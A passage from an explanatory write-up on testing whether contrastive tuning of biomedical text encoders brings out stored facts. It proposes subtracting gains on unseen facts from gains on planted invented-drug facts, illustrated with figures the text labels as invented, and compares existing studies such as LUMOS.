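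The researchers rank candidates by cosine similarity and record acc@10 for both groups. They tune the encoder for 200 steps on ordinary PubMed sentences that mention none of the invented drugs, and score it again with the same queries and candidate set. If T is the score on trained facts and U the score on unseen ones, with 0 for before tuning and 1 for after, the estimate of elicited knowledge is

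E = (T₁ − T₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

The rise on unseen facts measures what tuning achieves without the facts, so subtracting it leaves the part of the gain that depends on them. E also excludes any gain from switching to cosine similarity, because the readout is the same both times.

All figures in the next table are invented. The candidate set has 1,000 entries, so ten random guesses would include the right one 1 percent of the time.

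| Invented case | Trained facts, before and after | Unseen facts, before and after | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real elicitation | 3.0 → 15.0 | 1.0 → 2.0 | 12.0 − 1.0 = 11.0 |
| Shortcuts | 3.0 → 15.0 | 1.0 → 12.5 | 12.0 − 11.5 = 0.5 |
| Some of each | 3.0 → 15.0 | 1.0 → 6.0 | 12.0 − 5.0 = 7.0 |

An ordinary test would show the same rise from 3 to 15 percent in all three cases. In the second case, the encoder has learned only that the answer should be a disease. If 80 of the 1,000 candidates are diseases, ten of them picked at random will include the right one 12.5 percent of the time, whether or not the model was trained on text stating what the drug prevents.

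With 1,000 facts in each group, the standard error of E in the second case is at most about 1.7 points, assuming the four scores are independent. An E of 0.5 would be indistinguishable from zero, while an E of 11 would be far too large to be explained by chance. Repeating the tuning with different sentences and random seeds would show how much E varies between runs.

The subtraction assumes that shortcuts help both groups equally. To check this, the researchers could train a second model with the groups exchanged, so that each fact is trained in one model and unseen in the other. Any difference in difficulty between the two groups would then cancel out.

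E could still be high if the encoder had learned only that a drug and a disease occur together. To test for this, the training text could describe each drug equally often as preventing one disease and as causing another. An encoder that had learned only which names occur together would rank the two diseases about equally for "may prevent", but one that had learned which disease the drug prevents should rank that disease higher.

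Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest adding a third group of facts, which the training text always states in the same words and the same place. If tuning raised scores for facts stated in varied wordings but not for this group, it would be bringing out links that already existed between the names. If it raised scores for both, it would be doing something that ordinary fine-tuning could not do for the biographies in their study.

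### How close existing tests come

Meng and colleagues did not run this kind of test on Contrastive-Probe, and the closest equivalents use other elicitation methods. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment has most of the parts of such a test. Its random facts take the place of an unseen group because they make the chance level predictable.

Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it in context. When models optimised for step-by-step reasoning failed to recall a fact directly, reasoning before answering recovered it 40 to 65 percent of the time if it was encoded, but only 5 to 20 percent of the time if it was not. If reasoning mainly helped models guess, it should have recovered more of the facts that were not encoded. But Calderon and colleagues sorted the facts by the models' behaviour, not by what the models had read. The facts that a model can't reproduce may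 also be harder to guess, which would enlarge the difference.

The LUMOS results allow the same subtraction for a different method, putting five solved examples in the prompt. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Questions | No examples | Five examples | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | 75.5 | 79.0 | 3.5 |
| Seen, web | 70.1 | 76.0 | 6.0 |
| Unseen, news quiz | 33.9 | 35.7 | 1.8 |
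| Unseen, current events | 32.9 | 36.6 | 3.7 |

Ye and colleagues compare the second row with the third and conclude that examples help a model retrieve what it has encoded but can't make up for facts it never saw. Averaged over both sets of each kind, scores rise by 4.7 points on seen questions and 2.8 on unseen ones, so E is only 1.9. For the two larger models, E is 1.4 and 0.4. These differences could easily be due to chance, since the news quiz has only 220 questions and its scores alone are uncertain by about three points.

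A high E for contrastive tuning would show that an encoder can store facts in a form that the tuning makes readable. It would not show how much of BioBERT's gain on MedLAMA came from stored facts, because real drug names contain clues that invented ones don't. It also wouldn't show whether the untuned model uses those facts to fill in a blank. Planted facts would also make that easier to test. Researchers could delete the link between a drug and its disease from the untuned model's vectors, then check whether the disease becomes less likely to fill the blank while the drug's manufacturer stays as likely as before.
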